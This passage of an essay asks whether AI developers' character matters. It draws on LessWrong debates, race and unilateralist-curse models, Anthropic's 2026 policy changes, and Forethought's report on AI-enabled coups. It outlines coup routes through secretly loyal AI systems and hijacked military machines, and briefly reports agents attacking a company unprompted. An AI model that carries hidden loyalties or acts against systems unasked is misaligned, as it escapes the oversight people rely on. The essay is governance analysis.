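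Another commenter, Unknowns, tried to say exactly what would be unreasonable. It would be to feel very sure of three things at once: that one is critical to a Friendly AI project with a significant chance of success, that Friendly AI has no significant chance without that project, and that the world is doomed without Friendly AI. Even if each has a 90% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is only about 73%. Yudkowsky replied that he certainly did not put it as high as 70%. He also wrote that success was not assured, and named the mathematician John Conway as someone smarter than himself. (Multifoliaterose, for his part, put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in a successful project below one in a billion, and readers accused him of overconfidence in turn.)

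One reader saw no point in "armchair diagnoses" and worried instead that the Institute was insular. It seemed to have no ties to universities, companies or government agencies with relevant expertise, and outside scientists had not tested its ideas. The reader wanted it to publish in peer-reviewed journals and face sceptics. Others replied that it had about thirteen academic papers in preparation, and that LessWrong was a joint project with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed. Multifoliaterose had written to Bostrom, who told him that the two institutes had no formal relationship. The reader conceded that the Institute had some engagement with academia, but still thought it was not very much.

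This criticism is better than the diagnosis because anyone can check it by counting publications and outside reviewers, without guessing at a founder's state of mind. Outside review would also help whether he was vain or modest. Outsiders can check past predictions too, and a later critic relied on them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. The critic admitted a significant oversight in not explaining how he had found his examples, which left readers unable to tell how representative they were.

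### Would the team be sane enough?

Wei Dai asked a similar question about a whole team. He had independently reached some of the same ideas in decision theory as Yudkowsky, and he took the technical problem just as seriously. His post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, published by November 2012, began with the objection that trying to build Friendly AI the way Yudkowsky proposed would raise the risk of disaster. The usual answer was that it was too early to say, so a team should investigate whether the project was feasible and safe before anyone decided to go ahead. Wei Dai found this sensible, except that the investigation would itself be dangerous if the investigators were not fully rational.

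He feared that the researchers might be overconfident in their abilities and so overestimate how feasible and safe the project was. After developing a great deal of theory, they might persist because of the work they had already put in, which is the sunk cost fallacy. They might also become attached to their status and identity as Friendly AI researchers. Even if the team decided to give up, some members might refuse and leave to build an AGI with what they had learned.

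All of this requires only ordinary ambition, not a belief that one is the most important person in history. Wei Dai was also asking about a team that knew the danger well, so his argument would apply more strongly to a team that did not.

Commenters on the post discussed what "sane" means. One observed that a person's judgement can be measured at its best, on average, or by how often and how badly it lapses, and that these measures can vary separately. Another thought that in AGI research the lapses might matter most. A researcher who reasons perfectly 99% of the time but has occasional fits of rage might be more dangerous than a colleague whose reasoning is slightly worse on average but stable.

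Suppose a project involves 100 decisions, any of which could be fatal. A steady researcher has a 0.1% chance of getting each one fatally wrong, which adds up to a risk of about 10% over the whole project. A more brilliant researcher is usually ten times as reliable, with a 0.01% chance of a fatal error. But one time in a hundred he is furious or humiliated, and then his chance of a fatal error is 50%, which raises his risk over the whole project to about 40%. Anyone who watched the two at work for a few days would probably choose the brilliant one, because his lapses are rare.

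The example assumes that nobody can undo a mistake. In most jobs, colleagues would soon find and reverse a bad decision, so the brilliant researcher might well be worth employing despite his bad days. Temperament therefore matters most under the conditions that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which there is no second try. This is a problem for people who cite those conditions to argue that character is irrelevant, though they could answer that no existing team would get all hundred decisions right even on its best days, so the bad days hardly change the outcome.

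### How temperament could become error

Wei Dai's cases were hypothetical, and the participants in these discussions had no Friendly AI team to observe. But they sometimes showed the habits they worried about, or the opposite ones.

The most obvious danger is that a team will launch too early, sincerely believing that its work is finished. In 2013 Wei Dai argued in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* that a design for Friendly AI would involve many philosophical assumptions, and that a powerful AI might make them permanent. He told Yudkowsky he was afraid that Yudkowsky would solve the philosophical problems incorrectly "while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that he would fail to solve them. His example was metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Yudkowsky often used to say that he had solved it, but Wei Dai found the solution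 totally unsatisfying and had written several posts explaining why.

Their disagreement shows how a confident builder could regard a question as closed while a well-informed colleague regarded it as open, though it doesn't show which of them was right. At the start of the post, Wei Dai quoted a reply from Carl Shulman, a researcher at MIRI, who expected a team under the best conditions to demand very high standards of proof and recognise its own biases. For Shulman, one of the main reasons to organise a small team was to have people who could stop and abandon a design they could not show to be safe. Shulman thus accepted that character matters and specified the character required. Another commenter doubted that the philosophical problems had to be solved before AGI arrived, since people might build systems that left them in control and able to keep thinking.

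A team may also dismiss warnings. Wei Dai pointed out that philosophers have fully solved almost none of their significant problems, so a new team should expect to fail too. This is reasoning from the record of similar attempts, which forecasters call the outside view. Yudkowsky replied that the philosophers who could not agree about free will seemed to him "like entirely different sorts of creatures", and that he could learn little about his own prospects from their failures. He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who had explained free will in the same way he had. Yudkowsky would have been nervous if Drescher had also spent decades using the same methods on one of the problems that Yudkowsky meant to tackle.

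Wei Dai asked whether the comparison should include more people, such as those who first thought of utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory and failed to notice problems that others found later. His worry is fair, because anyone can dismiss the lesson of other people's failures by defining himself as a group of one or two. But the choice of comparison is often arbitrary, and in 2010 a commenter had complained that people who insist on the outside view ignore what they know about the specific case. Yudkowsky had at least said what would make him less confident, which someone who simply brushes warnings aside does not do.

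Wei Dai feared that a team would sensibly decide to stop and its reckless members would walk out with dangerous knowledge. This is almost the reverse of the usual story about dissenters, in which an arrogant leader drives out the cautious people and keeps the flatterers. A leader who handles disagreement badly makes either departure more likely, but even a tolerant leader can't prevent the one Dai feared, because those members would be leaving over the decision rather than their treatment. Yudkowsky gave a small example of handling disagreement well during his 2010 argument with Unknowns, when he asked readers not to vote one of his opponent's comments down so far that the site would hide it.

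Refusing inspection is harder to judge, because secrecy can be a precaution. A commenter on *The Importance of Self-Doubt* feared that the tools developed for Friendly AI would make it fairly easy to launch an AGI with random goals, in which case publishing them would be reckless. Multifoliaterose agreed that this could justify secrecy, but said that people whom nobody else can check must then meet very high standards of rationality and scrupulousness. In his opinion, the Institute's staff had not met them. The general point about standards is sound, because outsiders who can't see the work have to rely on the character of the people doing it.

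The independence claim does not cover the decision to launch, so launching too early is compatible with it. But dismissing warnings, losing critics and refusing inspection can also make the launched system worse. That contradicts the claim, unless nobody inside or outside the team could have recognised the fatal fault.

### Checks inside a team, and what they cost

One commenter on *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* said that, if they had to choose, they would rather design better social mechanisms than find more rational people. Others hoped that a well-designed team could use its most brilliant researchers without suffering from their lapses.

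A commenter suggested separating the people who assess whether Friendly AI is feasible from the people who would build it, since an assessor who will never be a builder loses less by concluding that nobody should build. Wei Dai had assumed there would be a single team told to keep reconsidering the question, and he thought there were probably better uses for the extra money. The commenter replied that the money might not otherwise exist, because Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who had published a critical review of the Institute in 2012, might be more willing to support an independent assessment than a larger building team. The commenter also noted that it would be hard to find people who understood Friendly AI deeply but weren't attached to being Friendly AI researchers.

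A second suggestion was to employ people whose whole job is to find faults. At least one group that wrote software for NASA had testers who were semi-antagonistic towards its programmers, and the programmers towards them. Cryptographers go further when they choose an encryption standard. Dozens of teams submit designs and attack one another's, and other researchers join in. A commenter proposed a smaller version with two groups, one trying to prove that a design was feasible and the other trying to disprove it, perhaps swapping roles partway through.

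Two groups that work separately can also estimate how many faults both have missed, as publishers do with proofreaders. Suppose one proofreader finds 20 errors in a book, another finds 15, and 12 errors are on both lists. The first found 12 of the second's 15 errors, or 80%, which suggests that she found about 80% of all the errors in the book. Her 20 errors would then imply a total of about 25. Together they found 23 different errors, so about two remain.

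The estimate depends on the proofreaders making their mistakes independently. Another commenter cited a 1997 paper by Hatton on whether several average versions of a program are better than one good version. Programmers working separately tend to make some of the same mistakes, although Hatton concluded that several versions still did significantly better. When two checkers share a blind spot, their lists of errors overlap too much, and the estimate of how many errors remain is too low. Shared blind spots are a serious problem for a team that recruits people because they share an outlook. They also limit how far mechanisms can replace character, since somebody has to hire critics who really disagree and listen to them.

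Wei Dai objected mainly to the resources required. He estimated that all the reasonable suggestions would require a project to double its resources or multiply them several times, and would slow its progress relative to people who did not care about Friendliness. A commenter gave a hypothetical example in which several governments can afford to build an AGI by 2090 but cannot afford a Friendly one, which is much more expensive, until 2120. The commenter doubted that all of them would wait thirty years when the first to act might rule the world forever. Someone replied that if the danger were proven, anyone clever enough to build an AGI would know that doing so meant their own death. But proving that one design is safe does not prove that every other design is deadly, so a government might still risk building one of the others.

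Partly because of this cost, Wei Dai thought that working on Friendly AI at that time would do little good compared with the harm of bringing AGI closer. A member of MIRI's staff replied that he had always expected the problem to need enormous resources, and saw only a slim chance of a non-profit building a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI. He still thought the work was worth doing, because an AI with 120 points of effort put into its safety would be better than one with 40. But a team that agreed with Wei Dai would stay out, and the people who remained would have fewer doubts.

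## The view that competition matters more than character

Bill Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) attacked the Singularity Institute's claim that governments need not regulate AI because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to cope with the problem. Hibbard thought history showed the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions, and he doubted that researchers would have much say anyway. They would publish their breakthroughs or sell them to wealthy organisations, or governments would seize them. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers, whose owners would set the AIs' goals. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power.

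Hibbard wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as governments restrain the makers of dangerous cars and household chemicals. He expected that only a strong public movement could achieve this.

Yudkowsky replied on 29 May that "There is no divine right of democracy". He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and that politicians with indignant voters behind them lacked the humility to survive the arrival of superintelligence. This criticism of overconfidence could apply just as easily to clever researchers, so it gives no reason to trust the brightest laboratory unless the people there are humbler than the politicians. Hibbard did not explain how voters would tell a safe design from an unsafe one.

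Hibbard's argument depended on organisations having selfish goals. Later writers reached a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone was especially greedy.

### A race between identical teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's level of precaution is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

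Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. All the teams have the same preferences and know exactly what risk they are taking. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

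Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The paper's authors thought this was close to the situation at the time, since AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team reduces its precautions by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

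s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least as large as e × n.

For example, suppose μ is 2 and enmity is 1, so two teams' abilities can differ by up to two points, and a team gains one point by abandoning all precautions. In a race between two teams, both will take full precautions, but in a race between five, each will take only 40% of them, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the five teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to 20%.

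All five teams cut precautions by the same amount, so the most capable one still wins, as it would have if they had all been careful.

Knowing more about capability makes things worse. These are the risks of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
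| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. When every team's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team, divided by enmity. If enmity is 1, a leader 0.3 points ahead will take 30% of full precautions, because it could lose the lead if it took more.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only the weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

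The model shows how competition could make identical, well-informed teams careless. Character still matters, because enmity is partly an attitude and grows when a team distrusts a rival's motives. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and wrote, "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." They also assumed that a team can achieve complete safety by giving up speed, which Yudkowsky and Soares would deny. If nobody yet knows which precautions work, competition may bring the launch forward but have little effect on the outcome.

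### One mistaken team is enough

The teams in the race know how dangerous their systems are. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who want only the common good but have to estimate whether an action would serve it. If any one of them can act alone, the person who acts tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm. For instance, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm, and they became the country's most reviled pest.

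If each of N people has an independent probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of them makes the mistake is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose five teams each independently have a 10% chance of mistaking an unsafe AI for a safe one. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one launches an unsafe AI is about 41%. With ten teams it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. To bring the risk for five teams down to 10%, each would have to reduce its chance of error to about 2%.

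Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse at auctions. Bidders may be right on average about what a painting is worth, but the one with the highest estimate wins and probably pays too much. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the most favourable of five estimates will on average be about 1.2 too high, and the most favourable of twenty about 1.9.

The field therefore selects for overconfidence even if nobody in it is unusually arrogant. After an accident, people would find that the team that launched had been far too sure of itself. They might conclude that its leaders had a flaw the others lacked, when the leaders had only made the largest of several ordinary errors. Judging the leaders' character requires evidence beyond the launch itself, such as how the team treated earlier warnings.

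Character still matters under the curse, because it affects p. Suppose that four careful teams each have a 2% chance of making the mistake, and a reckless fifth has a 40% chance. The average is still about 10%, and the chance of at least one launch is about 45%. The reckless team would be involved in nine out of ten of these cases. Replacing it with another careful team would reduce the chance of a launch to just under 10%.

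The curse does undermine the hope that one good team will be enough. If one of the five original teams became infallible and the others stayed as they were, the risk would fall only from 41% to 34%.

These figures assume that the teams make their mistakes independently. Teams that read the same papers and run the same tests will often be wrong together. If the teams always reached the same verdict, the chance of a launch would stay at 10%, however many teams there were. The true figure for AI laboratories is unknown, but it is probably between 10% and the figure for independent mistakes.

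People can avoid the curse by sharing their data and reasoning, or by deferring to the group. They can also correct for it privately by asking, before they act, what the action is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and declined. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a person alone could act on any apparent benefit above zero, but each person in a group of two should act only if it is above 0.54, and in a group of four only if it is above 1. A builder who thinks the others declined because they are less intelligent will not make this correction.

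Deference also has costs. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede history does not clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to deference as a general rule, but it is weaker for AGI if the fears about AGI are right, because the curse is worst when nobody can undo the action.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

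Anthropic provides a recent test of this view. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it pledged to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. In the introduction to the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blamed "a collective action problem" and argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

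The new policy still contains promises to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors can already make such arguments, it will wait until it can too. It makes no promise to delay when the race is close and some of its rivals are careless. This closely resembles the race model, where the leading team uses its lead to take precautions and can take few when the lead is small. In an update that April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, but this does not commit it to pausing.

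The episode partly supports the competition view. A company that had made safety part of its identity gave up a demanding promise and named its competitors as a reason. However, this is the company's own explanation, and competition was only part of it. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might not be able to build some of the strongest safeguards alone.

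Anthropic also said that no rival had yet forced it into the choice it feared, between pausing and falling behind. It changed the policy in anticipation of that choice, which a critic could see as a failure of resolve. According to Semafor, a board member defended the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up before they reached the Sirens because he knew he would want to be free when he heard them.

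One case can't show whether everyone would have yielded to the pressure the company faced or whether other leaders would have kept the promise. Seeing a company with different leaders in the same position would help. Competition also doesn't always lower standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first policy.

### Slowing down together

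Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make AI's risks more acute. He no longer considered investing in safety sufficient, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thought that an extra year or two of research with current models might greatly reduce the danger. The 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense to him, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

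He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators were the only part of the plan that Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither had endorsed the full plan. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

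Bostrom and colleagues' argument about the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one party can spoil a joint effort, such as an agreement to slow down. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping to the agreement, the chance that all five do is 59%.

Evaluators could improve those odds by letting each company check that its rivals are keeping their commitments. To agree on something safer than the race, companies would need to know what precautions their rivals are taking. Sharing that information is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning, which concerns knowledge of capabilities.

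How much the evaluators can reveal is still in question. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company began giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware and office space, but no access to customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies still choose their own reviewers.

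In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive the race, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He did not want the industry to regulate itself. His objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a company in the lead has less to lose from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up.

Anthropic then slowed down somewhat on its own. On 30 November it announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The voluntary wait was thus less than a quarter as long as the one he wanted for everyone, which is roughly what the competition view would predict, though the strongest form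 of that view would predict no delay at all. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. Perhaps it cost the company little, or perhaps a reputation for care is worth something to a company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

### Leaders also start races

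Developers face pressure from the race, but they also decide whether to join it and how fast to move. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that accompanied the November announcement, Amodei (2026) said the risks of building AI depended heavily on the builders' choices, and rejected the idea that it was like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its methods. He wrote that this works better for a company at the front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

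Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, responded to this admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by arguing that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

Both models support him up to a point. In the race model, with μ at 2, enmity at 1 and nobody's capability known, a fifth team raises the risk from 50% to 60%, even if its founders joined because they were worried about the other four. In the unilateralist's curse, a newcomer that never makes a mistake neither adds nor removes risk. A careful company can reduce the total risk only by changing what the others do, and neither model includes a way to do that.

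Amodei says Anthropic can influence the rest of the industry in several ways. Other companies can adopt published safety techniques, and detailed reports on risk can help the public oversee the industry. He also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices after hearing this from a few candidates. This is plausible, but he is reporting on his own strategy. The case for founding Anthropic depends on whether such effects outweigh the company's acceleration of AI development, and nobody has measured either.

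A leader can also start a race by misjudging a rival. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

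Scott Alexander thinks people are often too quick to assume that AI is a race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he points out that Thomas Edison's descendants do not rule the world, and that every developed country now has electricity. He argues that coming first would be decisive in a hard takeoff, but that the winner would have no chance to correct its AI as it grew more capable, and would probably lose control of it. He accepts that if someone did learn how to align AI, it would be good for them to come first. His argument is less reassuring about ordinary military rivalry, since he accepts that a modest lead might decide a badly timed war.

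If Alexander is right, some of the pressure on developers comes from their own beliefs about what winning would bring and how close their rivals are. An overconfident leader can misjudge both and speed up, which gives competitors a real reason to speed up too, so the effects of competition are hard to separate from those of character.

By November 2026 Amodei was calling for regulators with the power to block a model's training or release, which was close to what Hibbard had wanted in 2003. He argued that voluntary measures were not enough because a single company that refused them could endanger the public. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Regulators could stop a company from launching a system too early, but they would also have to decide whose purposes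 a controllable system should serve.

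## The view that builders' values decide what an obedient AI does

Asking whose purposes an AI should serve makes little sense while nobody can make it serve anyone's. The independence claim depends on that inability, because builders' goodwill offers no protection if it does not determine the system's goals. But if someone solves alignment, builders' intentions can determine those goals, whether the intentions are good or malicious. The system then does what its owners want, so they control how its power is used.

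In a February 2026 podcast interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compared the extreme case, a wholly obedient AI, to a hammer, which its owner can use on a nail or on somebody's head. Present chatbots are not quite like this, because they refuse some requests. But the company that trains a chatbot decides what it will refuse, so refusals move some power from the user to the builder.

### Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral

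When Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, they planned to share its work with everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would help "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, and that if many people had AIs, they would probably restrain the occasional villain. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could oppose whoever got hold of it.

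Scott Alexander feared careless developers more than malicious ones. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he wrote that if a malicious "Dr. Evil" ever used a superintelligence, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", since it would mean that somebody could control one. His careless developer, Dr. Amoral, ignores the danger of losing control and simply wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race against Dr. Good because he skips testing, while Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe. If Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can skip most of the research as well.

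The names are slightly misleading, because Dr. Amoral might sincerely want to cure cancer. Dr. Good differs from him in understanding the danger and being patient. A precaution against Dr. Evil, who has bad values, may help Dr. Amoral, who has bad judgement, and vice versa. Alexander imagined people in 1920 who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb. They invented a bomb that anyone could make from car parts, although a small mistake in building it would blow up half the world, and sent the instructions to every household. No country could then monopolise the bomb, but both hemispheres were destroyed within a week.

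Alexander did think it would matter who controlled AI if progress was slow and control was easy. It would also matter if an AI could very quickly become more powerful than the American military and still do what its owner wanted, but then publishing the research would help malicious people. In most other cases, he expected governments to restrain a company that became too powerful. Even if Google secretly took over the world, he was not sure that its co-founder Larry Page, with a superintelligence to help him and plenty for everyone, would be worse than existing rulers. He preferred constitutional government, but thought losing it would be far less bad than human extinction.

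That comparison considers how bad the outcomes are but leaves out how likely they are. Someone who thinks alignment will probably be solved, and that power will probably then be abused, could reasonably put more effort into preventing tyranny. MacAskill also gave Wiblin two reasons to doubt that a world ruler would resemble an ordinary executive. The people who reach supreme power are not a random sample, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao show, and once they have it, nobody around them can safely disagree. A founder's decency may therefore be weak evidence about who will eventually control the system.

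OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever accepted part of Alexander's argument. He agreed that in a hard takeoff, open-sourcing everything could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI (quoted in Willison, 2024). He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* instead rejects the premise, arguing that a fast takeoff is unlikely because an AI has to interact with the world to gain knowledge. It adds that an early human-level AI would use too many resources to hide easily, so governments could find and stop secret projects if the public demanded it.

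### How a small group could take power

Alexander and Hibbard both relied on governments to keep AI developers in check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to use AI to seize power.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this check, because an institution's leader could replace its staff with systems loyal only to him. Somebody could also give AI systems a secret loyalty that their other users cannot detect. A few people might gain sole access to AI that far surpasses human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. Each of these makes the others easier. For example,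 an executive whose AI researchers obey only him can order them to build secret loyalties into the next model.

The report describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

- An army might buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The head of state could then give them an illegal order.
- An AI company's chief executive could make its internal systems secretly loyal to him. They would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to the systems that the company supplies to the army.
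- A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take over the army's machines. This would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them, since they might share the same weaknesses.
- A company with automated laboratories and factories could design and build its own weapons before the government noticed.

The plotters would need to control only part of the army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past if they could keep the other forces from intervening. AI could also help with a conventional coup. More than 200 such coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. If most officers took advice from the same AI system, plotters who controlled it could use it to tell all those officers that the coup had already succeeded.

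These routes require AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025. Forethought acknowledged that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult at the time, because many people would have to do the work. That protection would disappear if AI did the work instead.

Forethought proposes safeguards that do not depend on the builders being good people. It wants companies to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. It also wants security measures that even the most senior executives cannot bypass, different teams controlling different stages of development, and independent auditors who can inspect the models and their training data. For armies, it recommends buying AI from several developers and ensuring that nobody personally commands enough of it to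 stage a coup.

Someone still has to adopt these rules, and a powerful leader might remove them. Forethought replies that a leader cannot rewrite a government contract alone, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. If so, a leader who has behaved well so far may have done so only because no such opportunity has arisen.

A rule that AI must obey the law also leaves open who interprets the law. If every system deferred to a committee's interpretation, the committee could itself stage a coup.

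MacAskill would prefer a coalition of democracies to a project run by one country. Suppose each of five countries independently has a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian. The chance that all five do is about 0.03%, but the chance that at least one does is 67%. The coalition is therefore much safer than a single country if any remaining democracy can block the others, but much more dangerous if any one member can take control of the AI. Bostrom and colleagues' unilateralist is in the second situation, where one member can act alone. Real countries influence one another, so 0.03% is probably too low.

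### Power in anybody's hands

Sharing access to AI widely makes a coup harder, but it also gives dangerous abilities to more people. Forethought would share access to AI's strategic skills where possible, but limit access to its weapon-making skills to a few bodies that monitor one another. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) doubts that such restrictions can last. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) confers, whether people or runaway machines wield it.

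Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and electronics, and to nuclear weapons. He fears there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill nearly everyone, and that superintelligence would find it much sooner than people. Some people would use it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the cult's nerve gas to kill over four million people.

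A well-behaved AI would refuse to help such a cult, but Nielsen thinks other people will build or modify systems that do not refuse. He cites researchers who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. If one person in a million would use a recipe for ruin, and a million people can get it, the chance that at least one of them will use it is about 63%. By then, the original builders' kindness would matter very little, except through what they had chosen to build and release.

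Nielsen also thinks alignment research can make things worse. Developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make ChatGPT polite enough to sell. Its success helped set off a race to build more powerful systems. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which is needed to win but can do harm if the swimmer trains nothing else. He therefore favours work on governance and on defences outside the AI companies, though he admits he has no complete plan.

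Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that if a single AI ends up dominating the world, alignment is the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that companies will pay for plenty of it anyway. This is a reasonable view of where one more researcher would do the most good, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's point about the outcome. If one AI dominates, what happens to everybody else depends on its goals, and so on the values of whoever set them. Nielsen's case against focusing on the builder is strongest when many people have comparable systems.

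### Would a selfish builder favour himself?

Some LessWrong readers doubted that a selfish builder would be much of a problem. One argued around 2010 that an AI that treated everyone equally would already give its creator nearly everything he could want. Extra instructions to favour him would gain him little, and they might introduce a fatal bug or be discovered by other people, so even a purely selfish person would be wise to build an AI for everybody.

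Even a self-interested builder should choose an equal share if favouring himself adds enough risk of losing everything. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1 to him, an equal share is worth u, and the added risk is r. Favouring himself is better for him only when 1 − r is greater than u. If an equal share is worth 0.99 to him, he should not accept even a 2% risk. A value that high is plausible for someone who wants health, comfort and a long life, because more wealth eventually adds very little to them.

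It is much less plausible for someone who wants to rule. Equal treatment cannot make everyone the ruler, so u may be 0.1 for him, and he would gain by favouring himself even at an 80% risk. In a December 2011 thread, *Selfish reasons for FAI* (Friendly AI) (snarles, 2011), a commenter named timtyler pointed out that some people's preferences involve harming others. MacAskill's argument about who reaches supreme power suggests that such people would be over-represented among those who have the chance.

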